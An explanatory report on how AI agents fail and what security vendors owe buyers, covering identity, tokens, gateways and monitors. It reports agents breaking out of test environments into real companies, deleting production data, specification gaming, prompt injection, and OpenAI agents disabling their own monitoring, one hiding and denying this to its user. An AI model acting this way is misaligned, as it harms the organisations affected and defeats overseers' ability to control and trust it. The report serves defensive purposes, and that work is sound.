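# What security vendors owe their customers when they sell protection against misbehaving AI agents

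## How AI agents go wrong and what security products offer

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain servers. Because an agent acts through real accounts, it can mistakenly delete a database, pay the wrong supplier or copy private files to a public page. Security companies now sell products that they say will find agents, watch them and stop those that act outside their authority.

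In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies wrote that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and warned of gaps in security tools and immature standards. A company that buys protection for its agents is therefore buying in a young market, and needs some understanding of how agents work and fail to judge what it is buying.

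### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to act on another system, such as to read a file or make a payment. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces the next tool call. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. A run is one complete attempt at a task, made up of many such steps.

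To pay an invoice, an agent might open an email, read the attachment, look up the supplier in the finance system, submit the payment and send a reply, which makes five tool calls. Harder tasks take hundreds. If each call had a one in 10,000 chance of going outside what the owner wanted, about 2% of 200-call runs would contain at least one such call. A company with 1,000 runs a day would see about 20 such runs a day. An agent that looks reliable at each step can therefore still cause regular trouble, though these figures are only a rough guide because real errors cluster.

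To reach other systems, an agent needs a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. The credential is often an access token, which lets its holder use specific systems for a limited time. Giving an agent part of one's authority is called delegation. Agents can also delegate, and some start "subagents" to handle parts of a task.

An AI agent misbehaves when it does something its owner did not authorise, whether or not an attacker caused it. An agent's access can be broader than its authority. For example, a token may allow an agent to delete every database in an account when its owner wanted only a small repair, and a system that checks only the token will let the deletion through.

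### Four sources of harm

Prompt injection is the best-known danger. The model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in content the agent will read and get it to serve someone other than its owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web search results can also carry hidden instructions.

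An agent can also exceed its limits with no attacker involved. The agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. In August 2026, the Australian publication GovTech Review reported a small case of this in *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change.

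Honest mistakes do their worst damage when the agent has too much access. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the agent used it to request the deletion through Railway's API. The API deleted the data at once, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but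 Railway has since recovered the database and reports that the customer has all its data back.

The remaining source of harm is an outside attacker's agent. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that used its models, ranging from hacking and fraud to surveillance, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attacker's agent is not on the victim's list of approved agents, so a product that monitors only those agents will not detect it, and the victim has to rely on its general defences against intruders.

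### The incidents of 2026

The fullest evidence of agents exceeding their limits without an attacker comes from AI developers' own disclosures. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It used 898 exercises, each with a secret answer that the model could reach only by exploiting a weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that were supposed to work alone on separate tasks exchanged messages and divided the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for its messaging platform.

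No human had directed the intrusion. The agents were searching for help with their exercises, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but many carried on because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring required more. Others read the messages and declined to take part.

The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. The cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered its systems too, and Fortune (2026) put the total at four accounts on four services. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly, although one internal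 team had noticed early signs in late May. The two companies would have needed different products to catch the intrusion, because OpenAI had to detect its own agents exceeding their limits, while Hugging Face had to detect an attack by somebody else's agents.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. It later added a fourth incident. The prompts in these exercises stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded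 user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real, but it continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also misbehaved by discounting strong evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

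These break-ins happened under conditions unlike ordinary business use, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the full safeguards that customers' versions carry. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack. Both companies have an interest in concluding that ordinary use is less risky, but their test results support that conclusion. A vendor who presents these break-ins as a forecast for a customer's invoice-processing agent overstates the evidence.

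The caveat does not cover two cases from routine engineering work that OpenAI disclosed in October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. In one, a researcher had asked an agent not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, during a search, and the agent treated this as a reason to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. The monitor, the software that judges whether an agent's actions are allowed, kept recording findings, but no human received them.

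In the other case, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the monitor. It left this out of its report to the user and denied it when the user asked directly. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that no system stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet, but it has suggested that the cause may be a "benign" excess of persistence. It is building tests to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular. The practical damage to a customer is the same under either explanation, because a monitor gives no protection during a run in which the agent switches it off.

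### Where agents run

Agents run in three kinds of place, and a security product's view differs in each.

Coding tools and desktop assistants on employees' machines work with those employees' files and logins. The PocketOS agent found its token this way. Such agents are easy to install, so a company may not know how many it has. Abdelwahab writes that many people now deploy software on Railway through an agent, and that they have a much wider range of experience than the engineers the company designed its service for.

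Other agents are built into online services that companies buy. Railway's dashboard, for example, includes an assistant that can manage a customer's systems and holds destructive changes for the user to review. The supplier runs these agents and decides which records and controls the customer gets. A security vendor can usually see only what the supplier's interfaces provide.

A company can also build agents and run them on its own systems, including rented servers. It then controls the software around the model and can record every tool call, but its monitoring can still have gaps. Zorz reports that OpenAI saw several cases in which an agent remained monitored but launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

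### The main types of product

Vendors sell four main types of product and often bundle them. The PocketOS deletion is useful for comparing them because the facts are simple and each type would have applied at a different stage of the incident.

Identity products find the credentials that agents use, give each agent its own, and restrict what it can reach. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, and an identity product could have replaced the account-wide token with one of those. Narrow access limits the damage, but an agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by writing the wrong data to a database that its job requires it to write to.

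A gateway sits between agents and their tools. It checks each tool call against the customer's rules, then passes it on, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. A rule against deleting live storage would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS if the call had gone through the gateway. But the agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token from the disk, so a gateway that covered only the company's approved tools would have recorded nothing. A buyer should ask which routes around the gateway remain open and who is responsible for closing them.

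Endpoint products are programs on a laptop or server that record which software runs, which files it opens and where it connects. One could have recorded the agent opening the file with the token and contacting Railway. Distinguishing that activity from normal work would have been harder, since human-written deployment scripts do much the same every day. Endpoint products also cannot monitor an agent that runs on a supplier's computers.

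A monitor, often an AI model itself, can assess the meaning of an agent's actions by reading its tool calls alongside the task. It can judge, for example, that wiping a live database has no place in an unrelated repair. Whether this helps depends on timing. According to the OECD entry, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for a person to read an alert and respond, so only a monitor that held the call before it took effect could have saved the data. Products that only send alerts do not provide this containment, which means limiting or ending an agent's ability to act once something is wrong.

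Monitors also differ greatly. When Anthropic tested several of its own on its three main incidents, its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filter from its coding product would have blocked two of the three. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A catalogue could give all of these tools the same one-line description, leaving a buyer unable to distinguish them by it.

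### Who is responsible for what

When an agent causes harm, several companies can blame one another. According to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model's limits.

Cloud computing went through a similar confusion. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes how the industry resolved it by making the cloud provider responsible for securing the infrastructure and the customer responsible for securing its own data, identities, configurations and applications. The exact boundary depends on the type of service. Two industry bodies have now drawn up equivalents for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) was approved in May. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared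 Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) followed in June. It builds on an earlier scheme that spreads 247 control objectives across five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestration provider, application provider and customer. These roles do not include the seller of a separate security product. The government guidance does not fill this gap either. The passage that Biometric Update quotes calls on "developers, vendors and operators" together to build layered defences.

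A workable division follows from what each party can see and change.

- The AI developer answers for the model: how well it keeps to its task, how it responds to hidden instructions, what testing revealed, and which safeguards a customer loses by using the model outside the developer's own products.
- The customer answers for authority. It decides what each agent may do, which credentials it holds, who approves risky actions, whether backups exist and who responds to an alert. Nobody else knows what the customer meant to allow.
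- The security vendor answers for its product: that it works as described in the places it claims to cover, that customers know where it does not work, and that the product itself is secure. This last duty is a heavy one, because a product that can read every run and revoke every token is a valuable target.

In the PocketOS case, the customer had left a powerful token where the agent could reach it, and the model took a destructive step that nobody had requested. Railway said it had not made the differences between its tokens obvious and had given programs no way to undo a deletion. If PocketOS had also bought a product that promised to find exposed tokens on staff machines, the vendor would have owed it a warning about that token. If the product only filtered calls to approved tools, the vendor would have owed it a plain statement before the sale that the product would not catch direct calls.

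### Whether vendors owe more than the contract says

Contracts for security software typically promise that the product will perform roughly as its documentation describes, and they cap what the vendor pays if it does not. The argument for a wider duty is that buyers have trouble judging the product's quality even after using it, which makes it what economists call a credence good. A month with no reported incidents may mean that the monitor works, that the agents behaved, or that the monitor missed everything. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones. A vendor that spends money on detection will then lose sales to one that spends it on exaggerated marketing.

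A customer can learn little from a trial about how much misbehavior a product misses. Suppose a company tries a product for two months, during which its agents complete 50,000 runs and misbehave in five. The product flags all five. A product that catches only 80% of misbehaving runs in the long term would also flag all five in about one such trial in three. The company also does not know that there were five. If the product had flagged only three, the company would have seen three correct alerts and no sign of the two misses.

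One argument against a wider duty is that corporate buyers, unlike consumers, can test these products themselves. They employ security staff, can hire outside testers, and can stage misbehaviour instead of waiting for it. If a buyer stages 100 misbehaving runs and the product flags 95, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind probably lies between about 89% and 98%, which is good enough for choosing between two vendors. Buyers can also run records of past incidents through a product, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own monitors. On this view, a wider duty would raise prices for everyone, and careful buyers would subsidise careless ones.

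Testing answers part of the objection, but it covers only the failures that testers thought to stage. Anthropic has more access to its models than any customer will have, yet its pre-release tests did not reveal the behaviour behind its incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also overlooked the batch containing the fourth incident when it first searched about 141,000 records, and it later widened the search to roughly 481 million. A bank with a security department can repeat some of this work, but a firm the size of a typical software start-up cannot, and that firm may well be the one that keeps an account-wide token on a laptop.

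The vendor already has much of the information the buyer lacks. It knows which routes its product does not cover, how the product scored in internal tests and what it missed at other customers. Disclosing this is far less work for the vendor than discovering it alone would be for each buyer. Buyers with their own testers also benefit, because they can focus their tests on the weak points. This gap in knowledge supports a duty to disclose known limits and permit testing, whatever the customer's size. It does not make the vendor responsible for every agent that misbehaves, because the customer still decides what its agents may access and the developer still shapes how the model acts.

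## Finding agents and giving each its own identity and limited access

A customer can set limits on its agents only if it knows which agents it has and can tell them apart. Identity products first find the agents, assign a named person to each, and replace borrowed passwords with separate credentials. They then limit what those credentials can access, track who passed authority to whom, and withdraw access when the work ends.

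Every step uses the same example. A company receives 60 invoices a day, and Maria, a clerk in accounts payable, uses an agent to read them and prepare the payments. Large companies already do this. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices, according to the technology news site The Stack. Maria's login gives her access to her mailbox, a shared drive and the finance system, where she can edit suppliers' bank details, draft payments and release up to $10,000 at a time without a second signature. She begins by giving the agent her password.

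### Finding the agents

Maria installed the agent herself, so the IT department does not know about it. The finance system cannot reveal it either, because every action arrives under Maria's name. A discovery product therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spot:

- Endpoint software can look for known agent programs and their settings files on the company's laptops and servers, but not on a supplier's.
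- Network records show which machines contact AI developers' services, but an agent and an ordinary chat window can look much alike.
- The company's login system lists the outside applications that staff have connected to their accounts. An agent with a borrowed password does not appear there.
- Cloud accounts and suppliers' control panels list keys, software accounts and built-in assistants, if the product has permission to read them.

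WorkOS, which sells login software, advises companies to start by listing the non-human identities they already have. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Scanning for them can reveal forgotten agents, as well as credentials that a misbehaving agent might pick up.

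No scan finds every agent, but comparing two gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose an endpoint scan finds 60 agents, network records reveal 50, and 40 appear in both, so the company has found 70 different agents. The network records include 40 of the endpoint scan's 60 agents, or two-thirds. If the two methods are independent, the network records also include about two-thirds of all the company's agents, which puts the total near 75 and leaves about five unfound. The true number is probably higher, because an agent missed by one method is often missed by the other. A vendor that reports "70 agents found" should also say where it searched and where it couldn't.

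The search also has to continue after the first inventory. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told Fierce Network to expect "a very large proliferation of non-human identities" (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*).

### Naming an owner

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that connects a purchasing agent to an existing software account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke spending rules, contracts renewed at old prices, and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The agent has no named sponsor, so nobody was responsible for deciding what it should be allowed to do.

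An owner has to state the agent's purpose, approve its access, receive its alerts and retire it. The user of a personal assistant agent can usually do all this. An agent that handles money needs more separation of duties. Maria uses the invoice agent, but the head of accounts payable should own it. Whoever releases the payments should not be able to widen the agent's permissions without someone else's approval.

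Ownership records go out of date quickly because people change jobs, and a team mailbox listed as "owner" may go unread. The product should link each agent to the staff directory and require a deputy owner. If the owner and deputy both leave, the product should suspend the agent after a short warning period. Suspension can interrupt real work, so some customers will prefer an alert, but an alert is a poor substitute if the agent can make payments.

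### Issuing separate credentials

Sharing a password with an agent is the quickest way to get it working, and NIST describes this as a common pattern. Many developers instead use an API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average.

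SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets programs prove their identity without a stored password or other secret. An administrator first registers details that identify the program, such as its server and account. When the invoice agent starts, a helper program on that server checks the running process against those details. If they match, a central service issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name, which the helper renews automatically. The agent can then use the certificate to identify itself to other systems.

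SPIFFE establishes which program is calling, but not what the program may do or on whose behalf. The program's certificate stays valid even if text in a forged invoice hijacks the model, because the program has not changed.

A name can also be too broad if several running copies of an agent share it. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If Maria and a colleague each run the invoice agent under the same name, an investigator cannot tell the copies apart, so each copy needs its own identifier.

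Companies must also choose between permanent and temporary identities. SpruceID, an identity software company, proposes giving each agent a lasting identity with permissions that expire when the task ends. That suits the invoice agent well, because the company can compare the agent's behaviour in March and October, and the agent holds no payment rights between invoices.

Giving an agent its own identity and limited access can fail on an employee's laptop. The agent may have its own certificate, but if it can control the employee's browser, it can use the finance system through a session the employee has already opened. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that exposes only chosen files and connections. If a vendor issues separate credentials but still lets agents use the employee's session, it improves the records of well-behaved agents but does little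 to stop misbehaving ones.

### Limiting access to the task

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for letting one program act in another without a password. Maria signs in to her company's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and approves the agent's request. The server gives the agent a token with an expiry time and a list of permissions, known as scopes. The finance system checks the token and refuses anything outside those scopes.

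Scopes are often too coarse for this job. A finance system may offer only "read payments" and "write payments", where "write" covers drafting, editing and releasing them. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows much finer limits. For one invoice, a token could let the agent draft a single payment of up to $3,200 to one supplier's bank account on file, and expire after five minutes.

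The agent must not choose those limits. If it reads the amount from an invoice and requests a token to match, anyone who forges an invoice can set the limit. The authorisation server should take the supplier and the maximum amount from the purchase order, which the agent cannot edit. If the finance system does not accept such detailed tokens, a gateway can hold the broad token and give the agent access only to the drafting action.

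An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps. The agent generates this key along with a matching public key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent sends a new proof, signed with the private key, that covers the time and the address it is calling. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce that proof.

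DPoP doesn't stop a rightful holder from misbehaving, and it fails if the private key is stored in a file beside the token. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by the network company Cisco, calls for credentials tied to hardware. A security chip can stop a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the chip to create signatures.

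Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to replace the supplier's bank details and pay every open bill at once. The consequences depend on which credential the agent holds.

| | Maria's full login | Token for one system and one action |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it opens | Mailbox, shared drive and finance system | Finance system only; a separate read-only token opens the invoice mailbox |
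| Bank details | The agent can change them | The agent cannot change them |
| Payments | It can release any number, up to $10,000 each | It can draft one, up to $3,200, for a person to release |
| Exposure from 30 false payments | Up to $300,000, sent to the attacker | Only the first draft succeeds, addressed to the supplier's existing account |
| Lifetime | Until someone changes the password or blocks the account | Five minutes |
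| What an investigator can prove | Someone used Maria's login | This copy of the agent made the request for Maria, under a permission for this invoice |
| What remains uncertain | Whether Maria, the agent or a thief acted | Why the agent acted, and whether Maria had looked at the invoice |

With the shared login, the finance system records that Maria changed the bank details at 14:02, even if her agent did it. The network address can't show which of them acted, because both work from the same laptop. With the token, the company can establish whether it was Maria or the agent, which protects her as well as her employer. This works only if the finance system stores the identifiers (the next section covers those records).

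Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for tokens with narrow permissions. If an agent makes five tool calls for each of 60 invoices a day, Maria would get 300 approval requests and spend 100 minutes on them at 20 seconds each. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people approve requests by reflex to keep the work moving. If Maria approves only the release of each payment, she gets 60 requests a day and has a reason to read them.

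### Learning the limits from past runs

Someone still has to write the access rules, and an agent's needs are hard to predict. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can establish "least privilege", the minimum access a job requires, when it cannot foresee every action. One answer is to watch the agent at work and derive the rules from what it does.

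*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Ben Gurion University of the Negev that learns which tool calls to allow an agent. It records harmless runs during a trial period, then uses them to map which tool calls may follow which. It also groups similar inputs and turns each group into a pattern, such as an allowed form of file name, with limits on the time of day, length and duration. After the trial period, it checks every tool call against the map and the patterns, and it can interrupt the agent when a call does not fit.

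The researchers tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the system learned the rules from 60 harmless runs, then faced 40 new harmless runs and 10 that broke the rules. It caught 18 of the 20 violations, missing two by the IT support agent. It wrongly refused eight of the 80 harmless runs. Another six failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and the system flagged those errors too.

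The sample is so small that detecting 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Several of the published examples are also crude, including a malformed email address and a request that openly contains a system command. A 10% refusal rate would stop six of Maria's invoices a day, though half of the wrongful refusals came from unusually long inputs or slow runs, which a customer might tolerate.

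The quality of the rules depended heavily on the amount of data. With 10 sample runs, the patterns accepted practically any input. People should read learned rules before switching them on. Abaev and colleagues describe one sample rule as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but its pattern ends with an alternative that accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces.

For the invoice agent, learned rules would probably block a change of bank details, because that step never occurs in normal runs. If a supplier changed banks during the trial period, the system could learn to allow such changes. The method also depends on nothing going wrong while the system is learning. A vendor can reasonably offer learned rules as a first draft for the agent's owner to edit.

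### Passing authority along

The agent has to act with Maria's authority without appearing to be Maria. Token exchange, another OAuth extension, makes this possible. The agent sends the authorisation server Maria's token and its own credential. The server checks both and returns a new token that names Maria as the person represented and the agent as the one acting.

The standard lets whoever configures the server decide whether the new token names the agent and whether it is narrower than the old one. Leaving out the agent's name brings back the original problem in the records. A safe product names both the person and the agent, and grants only the permissions they share. Without that limit, a colleague who can view payments but not draft them could ask the agent to draft one.

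Limiting access is harder when agents delegate to other agents through longer chains. Suppose the invoice agent starts a subagent to read a scanned attachment. The subagent needs access to that one file and no payment rights. With only that access, it may still report a false amount if the scan contains hidden instructions, but it cannot draft anything. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a signed record of every handover, stating who authorised whom, when and for what. Each handover can reduce permissions but not add to them.

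Token exchange can list earlier members of the chain, but the standard does not allow the receiving system to base access decisions on those names. A proposed addition called Transaction Tokens would carry the context of a request from one system to the next. WorkOS warns customers to "expect to pioneer" if their designs depend on deep chains of agents.

Making agents more traceable also exposes more about the people involved. Flanagan worries that identifiers shared between services could let outsiders connect a person's activities across unrelated settings, and that an agent's instructions reveal more than browsing does. The finance system needs a record that the agent acted for Maria, but the supplier's website doesn't, so a product can give the website an identifier that isn't used anywhere else.

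### Ending access

The main advantage of short-lived tokens is that they expire on their own. Long tasks need renewals, however, and a badly designed product keeps renewing tokens indefinitely. Before each renewal, the authorisation server should check that the task is still open, that the agent's owner still works for the organisation and that nobody has suspended the agent.

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. The company should be able to revoke one agent's credentials without locking Maria out. Doing so should also revoke the credentials of any subagents and any long-lived token that the agent could exchange for new ones. Many systems check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. The section on stopping an agent covers how fast revocation takes effect.

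Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticises NIST's concept paper for leaving revocation out of its main areas of work. The criticism is partly fair. In the NIST paper, Booth and colleagues ask how companies should revoke agents' keys, and they list SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, as a possible tool. But they don't specify what vendors should build.

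### Where the standards stand

NIST published the concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues propose a laboratory project that would build working examples with commercial products and produce a practice guide. The project would first cover agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the first round would not cover a supplier's agent that contacts Maria's.

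Two blog posts have followed. The first, in August, reviewed bad habits such as shared passwords. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, covered design principles. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, describes the work as a potential project on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asks for feedback to shape a draft description, so no vendor can yet claim to follow NIST's practice guide for agent identity.

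Guidance on tokens is further along. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) came out in draft as IR 8587 in December 2025, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. The guidance covers how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

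Vendors can already measure their products against NIST IR 8587. In January, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source login system, and identified automatic replacement of signing keys and revocation of individual tokens as points to address. But the guidance concerns tokens in general, and the consultancy KPMG noted at the draft stage that advice tailored to AI agents was still to come.

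The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also at an early stage of its work on agents. Flanagan reports that at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the groups responsible for OAuth and for software identity across multiple systems met jointly to discuss what a client identifier should identify. A separate exploratory session covered delegation and tracing. IETF drafts on managing agent identity are working documents that anyone may submit and that can change completely before publication, so a vendor that advertises support for one should name the version.

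Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia now offers a platform combining controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Buyers will see many such systems before there is a common test for them.

### Can permissions stop a bad decision?

The main objection to relying on identity is that checking an agent's permissions doesn't show whether an allowed action is sensible. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity layer for agents will identify an agent without showing whether to let it in. A reader's comment under the NIST post makes the same point about companies' own agents: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

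Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* relays the Financial Times's account, based on four sources, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention.

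Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event very limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer enquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

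The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper said involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes the company as saying the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

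Critics accept that a person could have made the same error, but Gizmodo says that an agent made this one. Docker, which has an interest because it sells tools for isolating software, argues that the mistake was giving an agent a human operator's permissions in a system whose real safeguard was a colleague asking "are you sure?"

Both explanations can be true. The outage would not have happened if Kiro's role had lacked the right to delete the environment, and on the reported facts, a better decision by the agent would also have prevented it. For a security product, the cause that matters is the one it can control. Permissions are easier to fix in advance than an agent's decisions, so Amazon's diagnosis leads to a practical remedy. But some deployment jobs require deletion, and correct permissions for those jobs would have allowed the same mistake. One of Amazon's own remedies was mandatory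 peer review for production access, which adds a second person's judgement to the permission.

The invoice agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Even with a perfectly narrow token, it can draft a payment for goods that never arrived, as long as the supplier is real and the amount is under $3,200. The token can limit the mistake to one draft that a person has yet to release, whereas Maria's login would have exposed the company to a loss of $300,000. A vendor can fairly claim that identity controls limit the losses from a bad decision, but it should not claim that they prevent bad decisions, which is the job of monitors and human reviewers.

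For narrow permissions to work, the agent must also be unable to reach credentials with wider access. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access, as the PocketOS agent did. A product that issues narrow tokens should therefore also search for exposed ones, or the vendor should tell the customer to buy that service separately.

### What a buyer should expect as standard

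The basic tools for ordinary use within a single company are mature enough that a buyer should be able to expect them as standard features. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), design guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, which also published the responsibility framework, can help with a longer specification. A buyer can check most of the following features in an afternoon with a test account.

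- **An inventory with known gaps.** The product lists each agent, how it found it and where it cannot look. To test this, install three different agents without telling the vendor and see which ones appear.
- **A responsible person.** Every agent has an owner and a deputy from the staff directory. Disable both test accounts and check that the agent loses its access.
- **A separate identity for each running copy.** No agent needs its user's password, and the product warns when one can still act through the user's open session.
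- **Task-sized permissions.** Tokens name one system and specific actions, and those for payments or deletions expire within minutes. The vendor states which of the customer's systems accept only broad scopes.
- **Protection for stolen tokens.** The product uses DPoP or an equivalent where the receiving system supports it. Copy a token to another machine and confirm that it fails there.
- **Both names on delegated work.** Records identify the person and the agent, and a subagent cannot obtain more access than the agent that started it.
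- **Individual revocation.** An administrator can cut off one agent and its subagents while their user keeps working.
- **No control over its own limits.** An agent cannot edit its permissions, its owner or its monitor. OpenAI's two October cases, in which agents disabled monitoring during routine work, are reason enough to test this one first.

Vendors should label delegation between companies, deep chains of subagents, and rules learned from past runs as experimental. A customer that needs any of these should ask for a trial on its own systems, with fixed rules and human approval as a fallback.

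## Recording what agents do

Separate identities for Maria and her agent are useful only if the company's systems record both each time the agent acts. Investigators need those records after a loss, and monitors need them while the agent is working. A customer and a vendor may also need the records to settle which of them was at fault.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment of $3,150 that later proves false. A log entry reading "API call, 14:02, success" is little help to the head of accounts payable. A useful record contains:

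- the agent's name, the running copy, and the versions of its software and model
- the person it acted for, the task, and the permission it used
- the tool call and its target, such as a draft payment of $3,150 to supplier 208
- the rule that allowed or refused the call, with its version, because somebody may have changed the rule since
- any approval, including who gave it, when, and what the screen showed them
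- the outcome, including refusals and errors

It also needs a time and a run number, so that an investigator can put the steps of one run in order.

Refused attempts are easy to leave out of a log because they change nothing. If an agent tries 12 times to change a supplier's bank details and the finance system refuses each time, a log of only completed actions will show none of those attempts. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied, and escalated to a person or a more senior agent. The format also has codes for why an attempt was refused, such as a missing permission or a revoked agent.

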